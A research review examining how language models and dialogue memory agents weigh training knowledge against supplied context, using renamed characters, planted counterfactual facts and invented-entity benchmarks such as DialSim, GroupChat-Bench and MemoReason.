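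Kim and colleagues' interpretation would explain the extra drop in score if models sometimes answer from training data even when the history contradicts it. For example, after the names are swapped, the retriever might find the scene in which "Monica" goes to an audition, and the model might still answer "chef". With the original names, this habit would go unnoticed because the scene matches the show. With swapped names, each such answer is marked wrong, so doing this on just 2% of questions would lower the score by 2 points.

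Unanswerable questions, a fifth of the test, could produce a similar pattern even if the model's memory of the show never overruled the conversation. A model that remembers the show may be more likely to answer these questions, whether the names are original or swapped. That would reduce the gain from original names and increase the loss from swapped ones. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions in each name setting would show how much of the pattern this explains.

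Kim and colleagues describe replacing the names but don't mention changing the pronouns. Joey is a man and Monica is a woman, so if the script keeps its original pronouns, the swapped version calls Monica "he" and Joey "she". When both are in a scene and somebody says "he got the part", a model could easily think the remark is about Joey when it is about Monica. It would then give a wrong answer even though it had read the right scene and knew nothing about *Friends*.

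Language models do make this kind of mistake. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, gave the *Friends* characters Chinese names and had GPT-4 describe them from a scene. GPT-4 called Monica "he" when she was renamed Bojing, a man's name, and called Joey "she" when he was renamed Cuixia, a woman's name. But it still described Ross as a recently divorced man when he was renamed Meilin, also a woman's name. GPT-4 seems to have taken the gender from the name in some cases and from the story in others.

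Replacing Joey with John doesn't create mismatched pronouns. Such mismatches could explain why agents do worse with swapped names than with new names, but not why they do worse with new names than with the original ones. The simplest check would be to swap characters of the same sex, such as Joey and Chandler. If the extra loss from swapping disappeared, pronouns would be the likely cause, whereas a persistent loss would make the case for misleading knowledge much stronger.

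Consistently swapping the names of two men in a *Friends* script makes it no harder to follow for a reader who has never seen the show, because "Joey" and "Chandler" are just two labels to that reader. Apart from the pronouns, the swap makes the script harder only for a model that already associates the names with particular people.

Such a model could still go wrong in two ways. It might state a remembered fact, such as that Monica is a chef, and its wrong answers would then cluster on the option that is true in the show. Or it might lose track of which character is which and choose more or less at random, which would spread its wrong answers over all the options. The published name results give only the percentage of correct answers, so they can't be used to distinguish between these errors.

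Changing names could affect which scenes the system retrieves. It should make almost no difference to a keyword retriever such as BM25, which treats a name as a string of letters. If every "Joey" becomes "John" in both the question and the script, the same scenes match equally well. An embedding retriever is more vulnerable because it is a trained model and may have learned to associate Monica with kitchens.

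The DialSim results suggest that this was a minor factor. When the stored units were whole sessions, new names lowered Mixtral's score by 6.5 points with the keyword retriever and 5.4 with the embedding retriever. In another condition, Mixtral had no retriever and read the most recent part of the script. It scored 42.2% with the original names, 38.9% with new names and 34.2% with swapped names. The last two scores had standard deviations of only 1.6 and 0.7 points, so the gap between them is one of the clearer results in the data, and retrieval can't have caused it.

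Names can affect newer systems in more ways, because these systems use a language model during the search. The memory system A-MEM uses a model to generate keywords for each question before searching. Given a question about Joey's imaginary childhood friend, a model trained on text about *Friends* could generate "Maurice", which would help the system find the right scene. HippoRAG 2, another system in the 2026 tests, uses a model to choose which stored facts are relevant. In both cases, the answer would come from the history, but the model's training would have helped to find it.

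### Clues that survive a change of names

Besides the memorised plot, which Kim and colleagues concede a model may still exploit, other clues to the show survive a change of names.

Dates are one clue to the show that remains after the characters are renamed. They match the broadcast dates, so some questions ask about September 22, 1994, the day the first episode of *Friends* aired. A story that starts on that day and follows a group of friends in New York is easy to identify as *Friends*.

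The wording of the questions may also reveal who is speaking. The question about Rachel's boots, when asked in Chandler's voice, begins "So, could we BE any more curious", which anyone who knows the show can recognize as his. If the researchers changed only the names in such questions, Chandler's way of speaking would still identify him.

Jiang and Ferraro measured how often models can identify a work after its characters are renamed. They took 200 passages of about 312 words each from 11 television series, 9 films and 20 novels, and asked three models where each passage came from. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

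| Names in the passage | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| Placeholders, such as "P0" | 56 | 22 | 48 |
| Other English names | 56 | 52 | 58 |
| Chinese names | 40 | 24 | 32 |

With the third kind of replacement, such as changing Joey to John, the models still identified more than half of the passages. They did so from 312 words, far less text than the dozens of sessions a memory system may supply.

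Recognising a show takes much less knowledge than remembering who lived with whom in October 1996, so these percentages don't translate into points on a memory benchmark. They do mean that the gain from restoring the original names only partly measures what training contributes. Any knowledge that a model can use under both sets of names raises both scores equally, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other. If a model recognises *Friends* despite the new names and answers half of the quiz questions from memory, the comparison may show no effect.

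Jiang and Ferraro replaced only the main characters' names, because minor characters and passers-by can be dozens of times more numerous. A passage from *The Big Bang Theory* could still contain the name Koothrappali, which would make its source very easy to identify. Replacing everyone's name should reveal less about the source. However, the models did best with English names, perhaps partly because those passages read most naturally, and most researchers would also choose English names as replacements.

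### Renaming in story tests

In their main experiment, Jiang and Ferraro use renaming to study what they call verbatim recall, in which a model reproduces text from its training data instead of reasoning about the story. They ran three models on six existing tests of story understanding, three times each, with the original names and then with Chinese ones. In every test, the model gets the relevant text along with the question, so no memory system or retrieval is involved. The scores below are percentages before and after the change. The tests use different measures, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

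| Test | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the speaker of a line (TV shows) | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Link mentions of the same character (films) | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| Answer questions about a scene (*Friends*) | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
| Summarise an episode (TV shows) | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
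| Find mentions of the culprit (*CSI*) | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Choose a character's trait (novels) | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

The largest loss, 46.2 points, is on the test where the model has to say who is talking in a piece of dialogue with the speaker labels removed. Jiang and Ferraro take the loss as evidence that the models had been recalling the script.

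That is probably part of it, but changing the names also changes the test. A model has to know Sheldon to recognise him by his way of talking. It has never come across "Jie Zhang", and a short excerpt may contain nothing that connects that name to the voice. The researchers supplied brief character descriptions with the new names, but these made little difference. All three models scored about 30%, not much better than guessing among a handful of speakers. Changing the names removed both verbatim recall and ordinary knowledge of the characters, so the result can't show which of them the models had been using.

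The questions about *Friends* scenes match a dialogue agent's task much more closely. The answer is a phrase in the scene, so a model can find it without knowing the show. Losses on these questions were 2.8 to 5.7 points, about the same as the effects in GroupChat-Bench. Renaming matters most where the supplied text doesn't determine the answer, which is consistent with the idea that models use training data mainly to fill gaps in the text.

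Some of the other losses may have nothing to do with memory. The summarisation test counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Unless the researchers also renamed the characters in the reference, a good summary would lose points every time it mentioned one of them. Jiang and Ferraro write that they kept each character's gender, but their list for the television shows changes Monica to Bojing, so mismatched pronouns may have lowered the models' scores here too.

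The researchers also prompted the models either to retrieve the speaker's name directly from memory or to reason from relationships, events and personality. With the original names, GPT-4o scored 78.2% with no special instruction, about 77.5% when told to recall, and about 70% when told to reason. Jiang and Ferraro infer that the model relies on recall by default. This is weak evidence, because a model may not be able to control how it arrives at an answer, and an unhelpful instruction can lower a score for other reasons.

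The paper also reports that performance partly recovers when models get the new names along with the reasoning prompt, which tells them to work from the text. Its table doesn't support this. Adding the prompt lowered performance in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and test, left one unchanged and improved only two.

To check that the renamed questions were still fair, three people answered 100 multiple-choice items with the original names and then again with the new ones. The two who had never watched the series scored 46.2% and 60.7% with the original names, and 47.1% and 58.0% with the new ones. The third person, who knew the series, went from 86.6% to 84.4%. Nobody marked any renamed item as impossible to answer.

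This is only partly reassuring, because everyone saw the original version first, and practice may have hidden a real increase in difficulty. The one person of the three who knew the show kept almost all of their advantage over the other two after the names changed. We would expect this if knowing a plot still helps a good deal after renaming, but this was only one person, who had just read the same scenes with the real names.

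### New names as the standard condition

The first version of *DialSim* based its main scores on the original names and used altered names in an additional "adversarial" test. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version describes all character names as "anonymized or swapped" to reduce reliance on prior knowledge. In GroupChat-Bench, Kim and colleagues made new names the standard condition and kept the original and swapped names for comparison.

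New names are a sensible choice for a headline score. Suppose two agents have equally good memory systems, but only one is built on a model that knows *Friends* well. That agent will score higher with the original names and lower with swapped names, because its knowledge of the show then leads it to wrong answers. Neither difference is due to memory. With new names, the two agents should score much closer together, except on questions where the plot makes the show recognizable.

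New names are also closer to how people would use such an agent. A household assistant's training data contain nothing about the family it talks to, so they don't conflict with what it is told about who is married to whom. It also doesn't need to handle swapped names, such as Joey being called Monica. Each new name can match the character's sex, so the script stays grammatical and the pronoun problem doesn't affect the main results.

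The change makes old and new scores harder to compare. A DialSim result with the original names may include several points that came from training, so an agent that scores the same on GroupChat-Bench with new names has probably done somewhat better. Tests with the original and swapped names are still worth running. The original names are needed to measure how much a model gains from knowing the show, and only swapped names give the model a remembered answer that differs from the one in the history.

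## Planting facts that contradict what the model learned

Swapping names makes remembered facts misleading, but it affects every scene in the script and may make it hard for a model to tell who is who. Researchers can create a conflict more precisely by changing only the answer to a question. For example, they could rename Joey's imaginary childhood friend from "Maurice" to "Walter" throughout the script, which leaves the pronouns correct and the rest of the plot unchanged, and then ask the agent for the friend's name. "Walter" would suggest that the agent used the conversation history, while "Maurice" would suggest that it used its training data, because the altered history no longer contains that name.

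Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the supplied text supports one answer and the model's training supports another. Most measurements come from models that read a short document, and only a few come from agents with a memory system.

### Choosing the substitute

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) developed an automatic way to build such tests. They took questions that came with a passage containing the answer, and kept those whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number. They replaced every occurrence of the answer in the passage. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany".

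They chose the substitutes in four ways:

- An answer of the same type from the same set of questions, such as one person for another.
- An answer of a different type, which usually makes nonsense of the passage. In one example, the United Nations guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter.
- A person or thing with a chosen level of popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.
- Another name for the original answer, such as "Simon Peter" for Saint Peter. This creates no conflict, so it shows how much a mere change of wording upsets the model.

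Automatic editing makes some passages harder to read. The researchers judged that 84% of the same-type substitutes fitted their passage grammatically, against 98% of the original answers. When the researchers answered the questions from the passages, they picked the intended answer 82% of the time for altered passages and 91% for unaltered ones. Not all of a model's mistakes on altered passages are therefore due to its training data.

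The type of answer made a large difference. The model tended to follow the passage when Longpre and colleagues replaced a name with an answer of another type, but it tended to keep the original answer when they replaced a date or number. When they replaced a number with a word, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to those in its training. It was also more likely to accept a famous person as a substitute than an obscure one.

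### The memorization ratio

To summarise the results, Longpre and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage and asked them again with the altered one. If $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substitutes, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

Suppose a model answers 100 altered questions and gives 12 original answers, 68 substitutes and 20 other answers. Its memorization ratio is 12/80, or 15%. With only 80 answers in the calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 24%.

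The 20 other answers don't affect the ratio. A model that gave 3 original answers, 17 substitutes and 80 others would also have a ratio of 15%, although it would be a much worse reader. The ratio is hard to interpret unless researchers also report the share of other answers.

Longpre and colleagues inspected 40 of these other answers from the same-type test. Nearly half were inventions that appeared nowhere in the passage. In one case, the altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (the crazy chicken), and the model answered "the oiled bird". Another fifth were the original or substitute answer in slightly different words, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", which the strict scoring rule did not match.

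A low ratio can also mean that the model never learned the original answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open-weight models a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, followed by a question about the same fact. Some of the smaller models almost never named a book's real author when the prompt named a different one, but several of these models couldn't name any of the authors without the false statement either.

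The filter Longpre and colleagues used doesn't solve this problem, because a model given the original passage can answer correctly just by reading it. Researchers can instead run the no-history baseline first and plant false answers only for the questions the model gets right.

### Better retrieval, fewer remembered answers

Longpre and colleagues found that the ratio rose with model size, from below 15% to at least 50% on questions whose answers had occurred in the model's training set. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found that how much a model ignores what it reads also depends a good deal on how well retrieval worked while the model was being trained.

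They trained models to answer questions using 1 to 100 retrieved passages, then replaced the answer in every passage. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer on one set of questions. The first row is the earlier result from Longpre and colleagues.

| Passages in training / in the test | Answer retrieved in training set-up | Original | Substitute | Other | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
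| 1 / 1 (Longpre and colleagues) | not given | 17 | 47 | 36 | 27 |
| 1 / 1 | 48.5 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| 5 / 5 | 72.9 | 2.7 | 53.1 | 44.2 | 4.8 |
| 100 / 1 | 88.7 | 1.1 | 71.3 | 27.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 / 100 | 88.7 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 33.1 | 3.6 |

The number of passages a model receives at test time seems to matter little. A model trained with 100 passages had a ratio of only 1.5% when tested with one. The more likely explanation is that a model learns to rely on retrieved text if that text usually contained the answer during training.

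The "Other" column shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model is relying on memorised facts. The model in the last row answered all of these questions correctly with the unaltered passages, but gave the planted answer to only 64.5% of them with the altered ones. The original answer accounts for just 2.4 points of this 35.5-point drop.

Chen and colleagues also tested models with only some of the passages altered, so that the retrieved text contradicted itself. The models then preferred the answer that matched what they had learned in training. Researchers who plant a fact in a conversation history therefore have to change every mention of it. If one "Maurice" remained in a later scene, the model would be more likely to give that answer, and researchers could no longer be sure it came from training.

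### A measure for facts the model never knew

The memorization ratio needs an original answer, so it can't be used for people or places that the model has never come across. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a measure that doesn't have this limitation. They put many different statements in front of the same question and measure how much the model's answers depend on them. The susceptibility score of a question is

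$$\chi = H(A) - H(A \mid C),$$

where $H(A)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) of the answer over all the statements, and $H(A \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know which statement $C$ the model received.

For example, half of the statements might describe somebody as an actor and the other half as a chef. A model that always repeats the statement scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A model that answers "actor" every time scores 0. A model that picks one of the two jobs at random also scores 0, so a low score shows only that the statements had no influence, not that the model remembered anything.

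Du and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters on 122 kinds of question, such as the official language of a country. For each kind, they used 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 had invented. For one mid-sized model, the real entities had significantly lower scores on 73 of the 122 kinds with open-ended questions and on 61 with yes-or-no questions. Familiarity therefore makes a model harder to sway, though not for every kind of question. The score correlated fairly weakly (−0.23) with how often an entity appeared with its answer in the training data.

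Computing the score for a dialogue agent would take a lot of computation. Du and colleagues used 600 statements for each kind of question, and a tester would have to build a separate history and memory for each statement. The calculation also requires the probabilities of the model's possible answers, which companies often don't reveal.

### Measurements on recent models

These early studies used small models, some of them trained specifically to answer questions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five much more capable models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. One test put a false sentence before the question. In another, the model first answered the question without the false sentence, then received the false sentence and the question again in the next message. The table shows how often each model gave the planted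 answer. The last two columns are from a smaller test of 100 questions, in which the prompt told the model which source to use.

| Model | False sentence only | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
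| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

When given only a false sentence and a question, most of the models almost always repeated the sentence. They did so less often after stating their own answer. This matters for dialogue agents because their history often includes their own earlier replies. An agent that has already said Joey's friend is named Maurice may be less likely to accept "Walter" than one that hasn't yet given a name.

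DeepSeek gave the planted answer 53.4% of the time, kept its own about 21% of the time, and gave neither 25.5% of the time, for example by hedging. Its memorization ratio, which leaves out the cases where it gave neither answer, was therefore about 28%.

These percentages include many questions the models couldn't answer correctly even without the false sentence. Without it, GPT-5.5 answered 62% correctly and the other models between 40% and 52%. Well-known facts were harder to override. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the planted answer for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 71.0% of the most popular ones.

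Jeripity Venkata contrasts the high rates with those of Longpre and colleagues, whose models reportedly kept the original answer 47% of the time. This appears to be a misreading, since Chen and colleagues summarize the same results as 47% substitute answers and 17% original answers.

Popularity may not be the best predictor of whether a model will accept a planted fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least likely to accept one when the fact it contradicts changes over time or is disputed. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but used a rough measure (the number of edits to a subject's database entry) and mostly stable facts. Whether the effect holds for sitcom questions is still unknown, and it matters there because characters often change roommates and partners.

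The wording of the prompt can matter more than any of this. In the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, rephrasing the question changed the share of remembered answers by 80 percentage points or more in extreme cases. Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made the planted answer more likely for all 31 models. Unrelated text between the false statement and the question had no consistent effect. Adding 128 tokens of unrelated text raised one small model's rate of planted answers from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate for some newer models by up to 39 points. A dialogue agent's prompt nearly always contains unrelated conversation along with the evidence, so a ratio measured with one-sentence prompts may not apply to dialogue agents.

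Scoring by a language model can also introduce errors, because the judge has knowledge from its own training. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* tested how faithfully models turn structured data into sentences.

In this 2026 study, Kimi K3 rated the sentences about false facts only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those about true ones. The difference was three to four times as large when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was the judge. Multiple-choice questions and exact matching avoid this dependence on the choice of judge.

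### Planted facts in an agent's memory

As with swapped names, an agent may give the original answer because the model relies on its training despite having the altered scene, or because retrieval failed and the model had only its training to draw on. Suppose the retriever finds the altered scene for 75 of 100 questions, and the model gives the planted answer to 98% of those and the original answer to the rest. If it also recalls the original answer to 15% of the 25 questions with no evidence, it will give about 5 original answers in total, nearly 4 of them after failed retrieval. Repeating the test with oracle memory removes those cases and shows how often the model gives the original answer even when it has received the altered scene.

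Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced MemoryAgentBench, which feeds information to an agent over many turns. Its FactConsolidation task uses pairs of numbered sentences, in which the first states a true fact and the later one contradicts it. The agent receives between 6,000 and 262,000 tokens of these sentences in pieces and is instructed to memorise them. According to the prompt, newer facts have higher numbers, and the agent should use the newest one. Some questions require a single fact, and others require several, such as where a certain person's spouse died.

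With the longest texts, GPT-5-mini read the sentences directly and correctly answered 78% of the single-fact questions and 28% of the multi-fact questions. No other system got more than 7% of those multi-fact questions right. Among the memory systems that also appear in GroupChat-Bench, HippoRAG 2 correctly answered 54% of the single-fact questions and Mem0 answered 18%.

These failures are weak evidence that an agent answered from training data, because the history also contains the true fact. An agent that gives the original answer may have retrieved the older sentence. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) makes the related point that the task tests whether a system can find the edited fact.

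The results with shorter texts also suggest that memorised facts are not the main problem. With 6,000 tokens, the reasoning model o4-mini correctly answered all of the single-fact questions and 80% of the others. With 32,000 tokens, those scores fell to 61% and 14%. If the model relied heavily on what it had learned in training, it should have had trouble with the short texts too.

Other researchers have found failures in the memory systems themselves. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), a model had to sort the stored sentences into groups about the same fact. It extracted both groups it needed for only 34 of 100 multi-fact questions, and mostly merged different facts into one group. The system then deleted every sentence in the group except the newest, because it treated the older ones as outdated. *Use and Disuse* (2026) found that some updates disappeared when the system condensed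 its memory, and that the agent sometimes chose an old value even though it had kept the relevant evidence.

FactConsolidation would better test reliance on training data if researchers left out the true sentences, because an agent could then get the original answer only from what it learned in training. Comparing results with and without those sentences would show how many of the original answers came from outdated entries in memory.

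### Library versions and false memory

Conflicts arise more naturally in software, because programmers often have to use an old version of a library while the model has learned the conventions of another. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in a study of false memory, its term for an agent applying a belief where it doesn't hold. The term also covers agents that rely too much on their stored examples, for instance by doubling a number because all the earlier problems required it, but only the library cases involve a conflict between the agent's memory and its training.

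In these cases, the agent's memory contained four coding examples for a particular library version, and the new task required code for the same version. In one, the examples used a function called `unary_union` to merge geometric shapes, but the model reverted to `cascaded_union`, which it knew from training. The model's confidence did not help identify such errors. On two similar tasks with another library, its confidence score was 0.964 when it followed the examples and 0.959 when it reverted to an obsolete function.

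Tran and colleagues therefore tried to detect false memory from the model's internal activity before it answers. On the library cases, their detector had an AUROC of 0.716, meaning it ranked a random case of false memory above a random faithful one about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This score doesn't measure how often models revert to what they learned in training. That frequency would be hard to generalise anyway, because some prompts contained phrases designed to draw the model back to its old knowledge, and the main tests used a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

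The study suggests storing more examples as a remedy, since the model kept to the stored library version more often when its memory held more of them. Likewise, a fact that comes up in a dozen scenes may be harder for training to override than one that a character mentions once, so a better test would include planted facts of both kinds.

### When a model has good reason to doubt

These tests count the original answer as a failure, but it may be the sensible one. A well-informed reader who reads that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 will suspect a mistake. Longpre and colleagues concede that a model may have good reason to doubt their nonsensical substitutes. Some of the false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's study were almost as implausible. In one, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected it.

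The usual reply is that the instruction must specify which source to use. If the prompt asks for the answer according to the document, the model should give the planted answer even if it judges the document to be false, and the original answer is a mistake. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, such an instruction made all five models give the planted answer every time.

Instructions don't always work this well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer only from a passage and varied how believable it was. In one implausible passage, the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos came from a dance party. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned. Jeripity Venkata used single, plain sentences and open questions, whereas Sun and colleagues used longer passages and had the model explain itself before choosing among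 four options. Either difference might explain why the instruction worked so much better in Jeripity Venkata's study.

A strict instruction also changes what the test measures. If every model follows the document when told to, the result shows that they can, but not what they do by default. People rarely tell a household assistant to ignore its training before they ask about a cousin's job. It makes sense to run the test with and without the instruction, and to count original answers as errors only where the prompt or the question makes clear which source to use, for example by asking what the agent has heard in its conversations.

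Researchers can also avoid the problem by planting plausible facts. For example, an imaginary friend could as easily be named "Walter" as "Maurice". Turning Joey into a chef is riskier, because he would still go to auditions and the history would contradict itself. A model has even less basis for rejecting a planted fact if nobody in the text appeared in its training data. Researchers can arrange this by replacing familiar entities with invented ones, as in *MemoReason* (2026).

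## Replacing every familiar entity with an invented one

If researchers invent every person, place and organisation in a text, a model can't have learned anything about them in training. But a score on the invented text alone doesn't show how much familiar names would have helped, so researchers need a paired design, in which a real text and an invented one have the same sentences, questions and steps from evidence to answer. If a model then does worse on the invented text, harder questions can't be the reason.

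*MemoReason*, released in September 2026 by a team from the bank BNP Paribas, Sorbonne University and the advertising company Criteo, replaces every familiar entity with an invented one. It tests models on documents rather than conversations. The model receives a short text and one question in the same prompt, so it has no conversation history to search and no memory system. This setup is closest to a dialogue agent with oracle memory.

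### From one real text to ten invented ones

The team chose 100 texts about famous subjects, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles, and wrote 12 questions for each. The questions are of four kinds. Extractive questions ask for something the text states outright. The other three kinds require reasoning: arithmetic, working with dates, or some other inference. Each text has three questions of each kind:

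- one whose answer changes when the entities change
- one whose answer stays the same
- one that the text doesn't answer, where the right reply is "Cannot be determined"

One invented text describes a country called Velanthor, which was liberated in 1938 and then had a short-lived Tessarine Commonwealth. In 1949 Tarvien Molquesp formed the current system, the Sovereign Pact Stability Council. The original is recognisably Wikipedia's introduction to France, which was liberated in 1944 and where Charles de Gaulle founded the Fifth Republic in 1958. A question about how many years passed between the two events has the answer 14 for the original and 11 for the invented text, but a question about which came first would have the same answer for both.

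Replacing numbers and dates at random would produce nonsense, such as a republic that falls before it is founded. The team therefore wrote rules for each text. If a report lists nine injured and five dead among fourteen casualties, the new numbers must also add up. Events stay in their original order, and a number that goes with a plural noun must be at least two. New values come from a limited range around the old ones, which rules out implausible values such as an age of 800. A solver then picks numbers and dates that satisfy all the rules.

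The new names had to be pronounceable, of the right type, and absent from Wikipedia and web searches. Some descriptions also had to change because they fit only one real person or thing. For example, "the greatest sprinter" could still identify a runner after the name was replaced.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, annotations and rules, and 15 people checked them, which took about 200 hours. They corrected almost half of the question-answer pairs. The team generated ten invented variants of every text, which gave 12,000 invented questions to compare with the 1,200 real ones.

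### How much accuracy fell

All nine models did worse on the invented texts. The first two columns of numbers show the percentage of correct answers across all 12 question types. The third shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on reasoning questions whose answers change.

| Model | Real texts | Invented texts | Reasoning, answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | −7.8 |
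| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | −6.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1 | 86.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | −6.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | −8.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | −7.8 |

The losses in the last column are statistically significant for every model, and they are similar in size even though the models differ widely in ability. Claude answered 4.3% of the questions about real entities incorrectly and 7.7% of those about invented ones, so its error rate rose by more than three-quarters even though its accuracy fell by only 3.4 percentage points.

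The overall losses are smaller because two-thirds of the questions either keep their answer or have none. On reasoning questions that keep their answer, the change ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models lost a significant amount. On questions that the text doesn't answer, some models improved and others got worse.

Among the questions whose answers change, scores fell most on inference questions, by 7.4 to 15.7 points. The paper's abstract highlights the 15.7% figure, which comes from one model on this one kind of question and has a confidence interval from 6.5 to 24.8. Scores on arithmetic questions fell by 1.4 to 7.2 points. The team suggests that training data contains so many arithmetic exercises that models handle new ones fairly well, whereas inference questions follow less regular patterns.

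Replacing the entities fixed some errors but caused more, and average accuracy does not show these changes separately. Of the questions Claude answered correctly on the real text, it got 5.5% wrong on the invented variants. Of the questions it answered correctly on the invented variants, it got 2.1% wrong on the real text.

More reasoning didn't close the accuracy gap between real and invented texts. The team ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. From low to medium, its accuracy rose from 90.8% to 94.3% on the real texts and from 87.7% to 89.9% on the invented ones, so the gap grew from 3.1 points to 4.4. High effort lowered both scores by about 1.6 points, so the gap stayed about the same. The differences between the three gaps could be due to chance. OLMo 3 7B Think, which reasons before it answers, did much better than OLMo 3 7B Instruct on both kinds of text, but its lead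 was slightly larger on the real ones.

### Replacing only some of the entities

The team also replaced between 10% and 90% of the entities. Accuracy fell as the share rose towards half, then levelled off or partly recovered. If familiarity were all that mattered, accuracy should have kept falling as more familiar entities disappeared. Claude's accuracy was 95.7% with no replacements, 91.9% with 80% replaced, and 92.3% with all of them replaced.

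A plausible reason is that a text with only some entities replaced contradicts the model's training data. If the text says Charles de Gaulle founded the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949, the model still associates his name with the Fifth Republic and 1958. An invented founder such as Tarvien Molquesp avoids this conflict because the training data contains nothing about that name.

The recovery is small, however. Six of the seven models tested regained between 0.4 and 0.9 points from their lowest score, and the seventh regained almost nothing. The team doesn't show that any of these recoveries is significant. They are a reason to replace every entity rather than most, but only weak evidence that conflicts make the mixed texts hard.

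### Few wrong answers are remembered answers

The drop might occur because models repeat what they remember instead of reasoning. A model doing this would answer 14 when asked about Velanthor. To test this explanation, the team took the questions whose answers change and measured how often a wrong answer on the invented text was the right answer for the real one. They call this the shortcut rate.

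The rate of remembered answers was between 1.0% and 3.2% on reasoning questions for all nine models, and never above 1.0% on extractive questions. OLMo 3 7B Instruct got the Velanthor question wrong by answering 9, which is true of neither Velanthor nor the real country it replaced. Most of the errors were like this, so although familiarity helps models answer correctly, they rarely fail by repeating a remembered answer.

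According to an appendix, the team calculates the share of wrong answers that match the remembered answer for each question, then averages over all questions, counting those a model never failed as zero. The published figures for the main test also fit this method. Claude's average of 2.0% over 300 questions therefore means that its per-question rates sum to about six. Each question has ten variants, so Claude could have given the remembered answer anywhere from 6 to 60 times, or in 2% to 19% of its 325 wrong answers. The upper limit is lower for the other eight models, so more than four-fifths of every model's errors were something other than the remembered answer.

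The shortcut rate also differs from the memorization ratio, which compares only original and substituted answers. Claude gave the correct invented answer about 2,675 times, so its memorization ratio would be at most about 2%.

Models may use remembered facts on the way to an answer even when the shortcut rate is low. A model that combined the invented 1949 with the remembered 1944 would answer 5. This would count as an ordinary mistake, because the shortcut rate includes only complete copies of the real answer. Conversely, a model that miscalculates might arrive at 14 by accident.

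A more serious objection is that invented names give a model nothing to recall. It might answer the question about France from memory but never answer 14 for Velanthor, because it doesn't connect the two. The team tested this by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. On reasoning questions, the four models tested had shortcut rates of 2.0% to 3.2%, each higher than with invented names by less than one percentage point. Familiar names therefore seem to make copying only slightly more common.

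Copying may have been rare in both tests because the prompt told the models to use only the document. Such an instruction made a large difference in the tests with planted facts. A dialogue agent might well repeat remembered answers more often if it had no such instruction or if its retriever missed the right scene.

### What else could lower the scores

Pairing rules out different questions as the cause of the drop, but the two versions of a text differ in more than whether the model learned about the entities in training. "Tarvien Molquesp" is also a more unusual string of letters than "Charles de Gaulle". The instructions for generating names excluded ordinary first names, surnames and place names, and required names that look "clearly invented". Models may mix up such names or copy them incorrectly more often, even if they don't use anything they learned about France in training.

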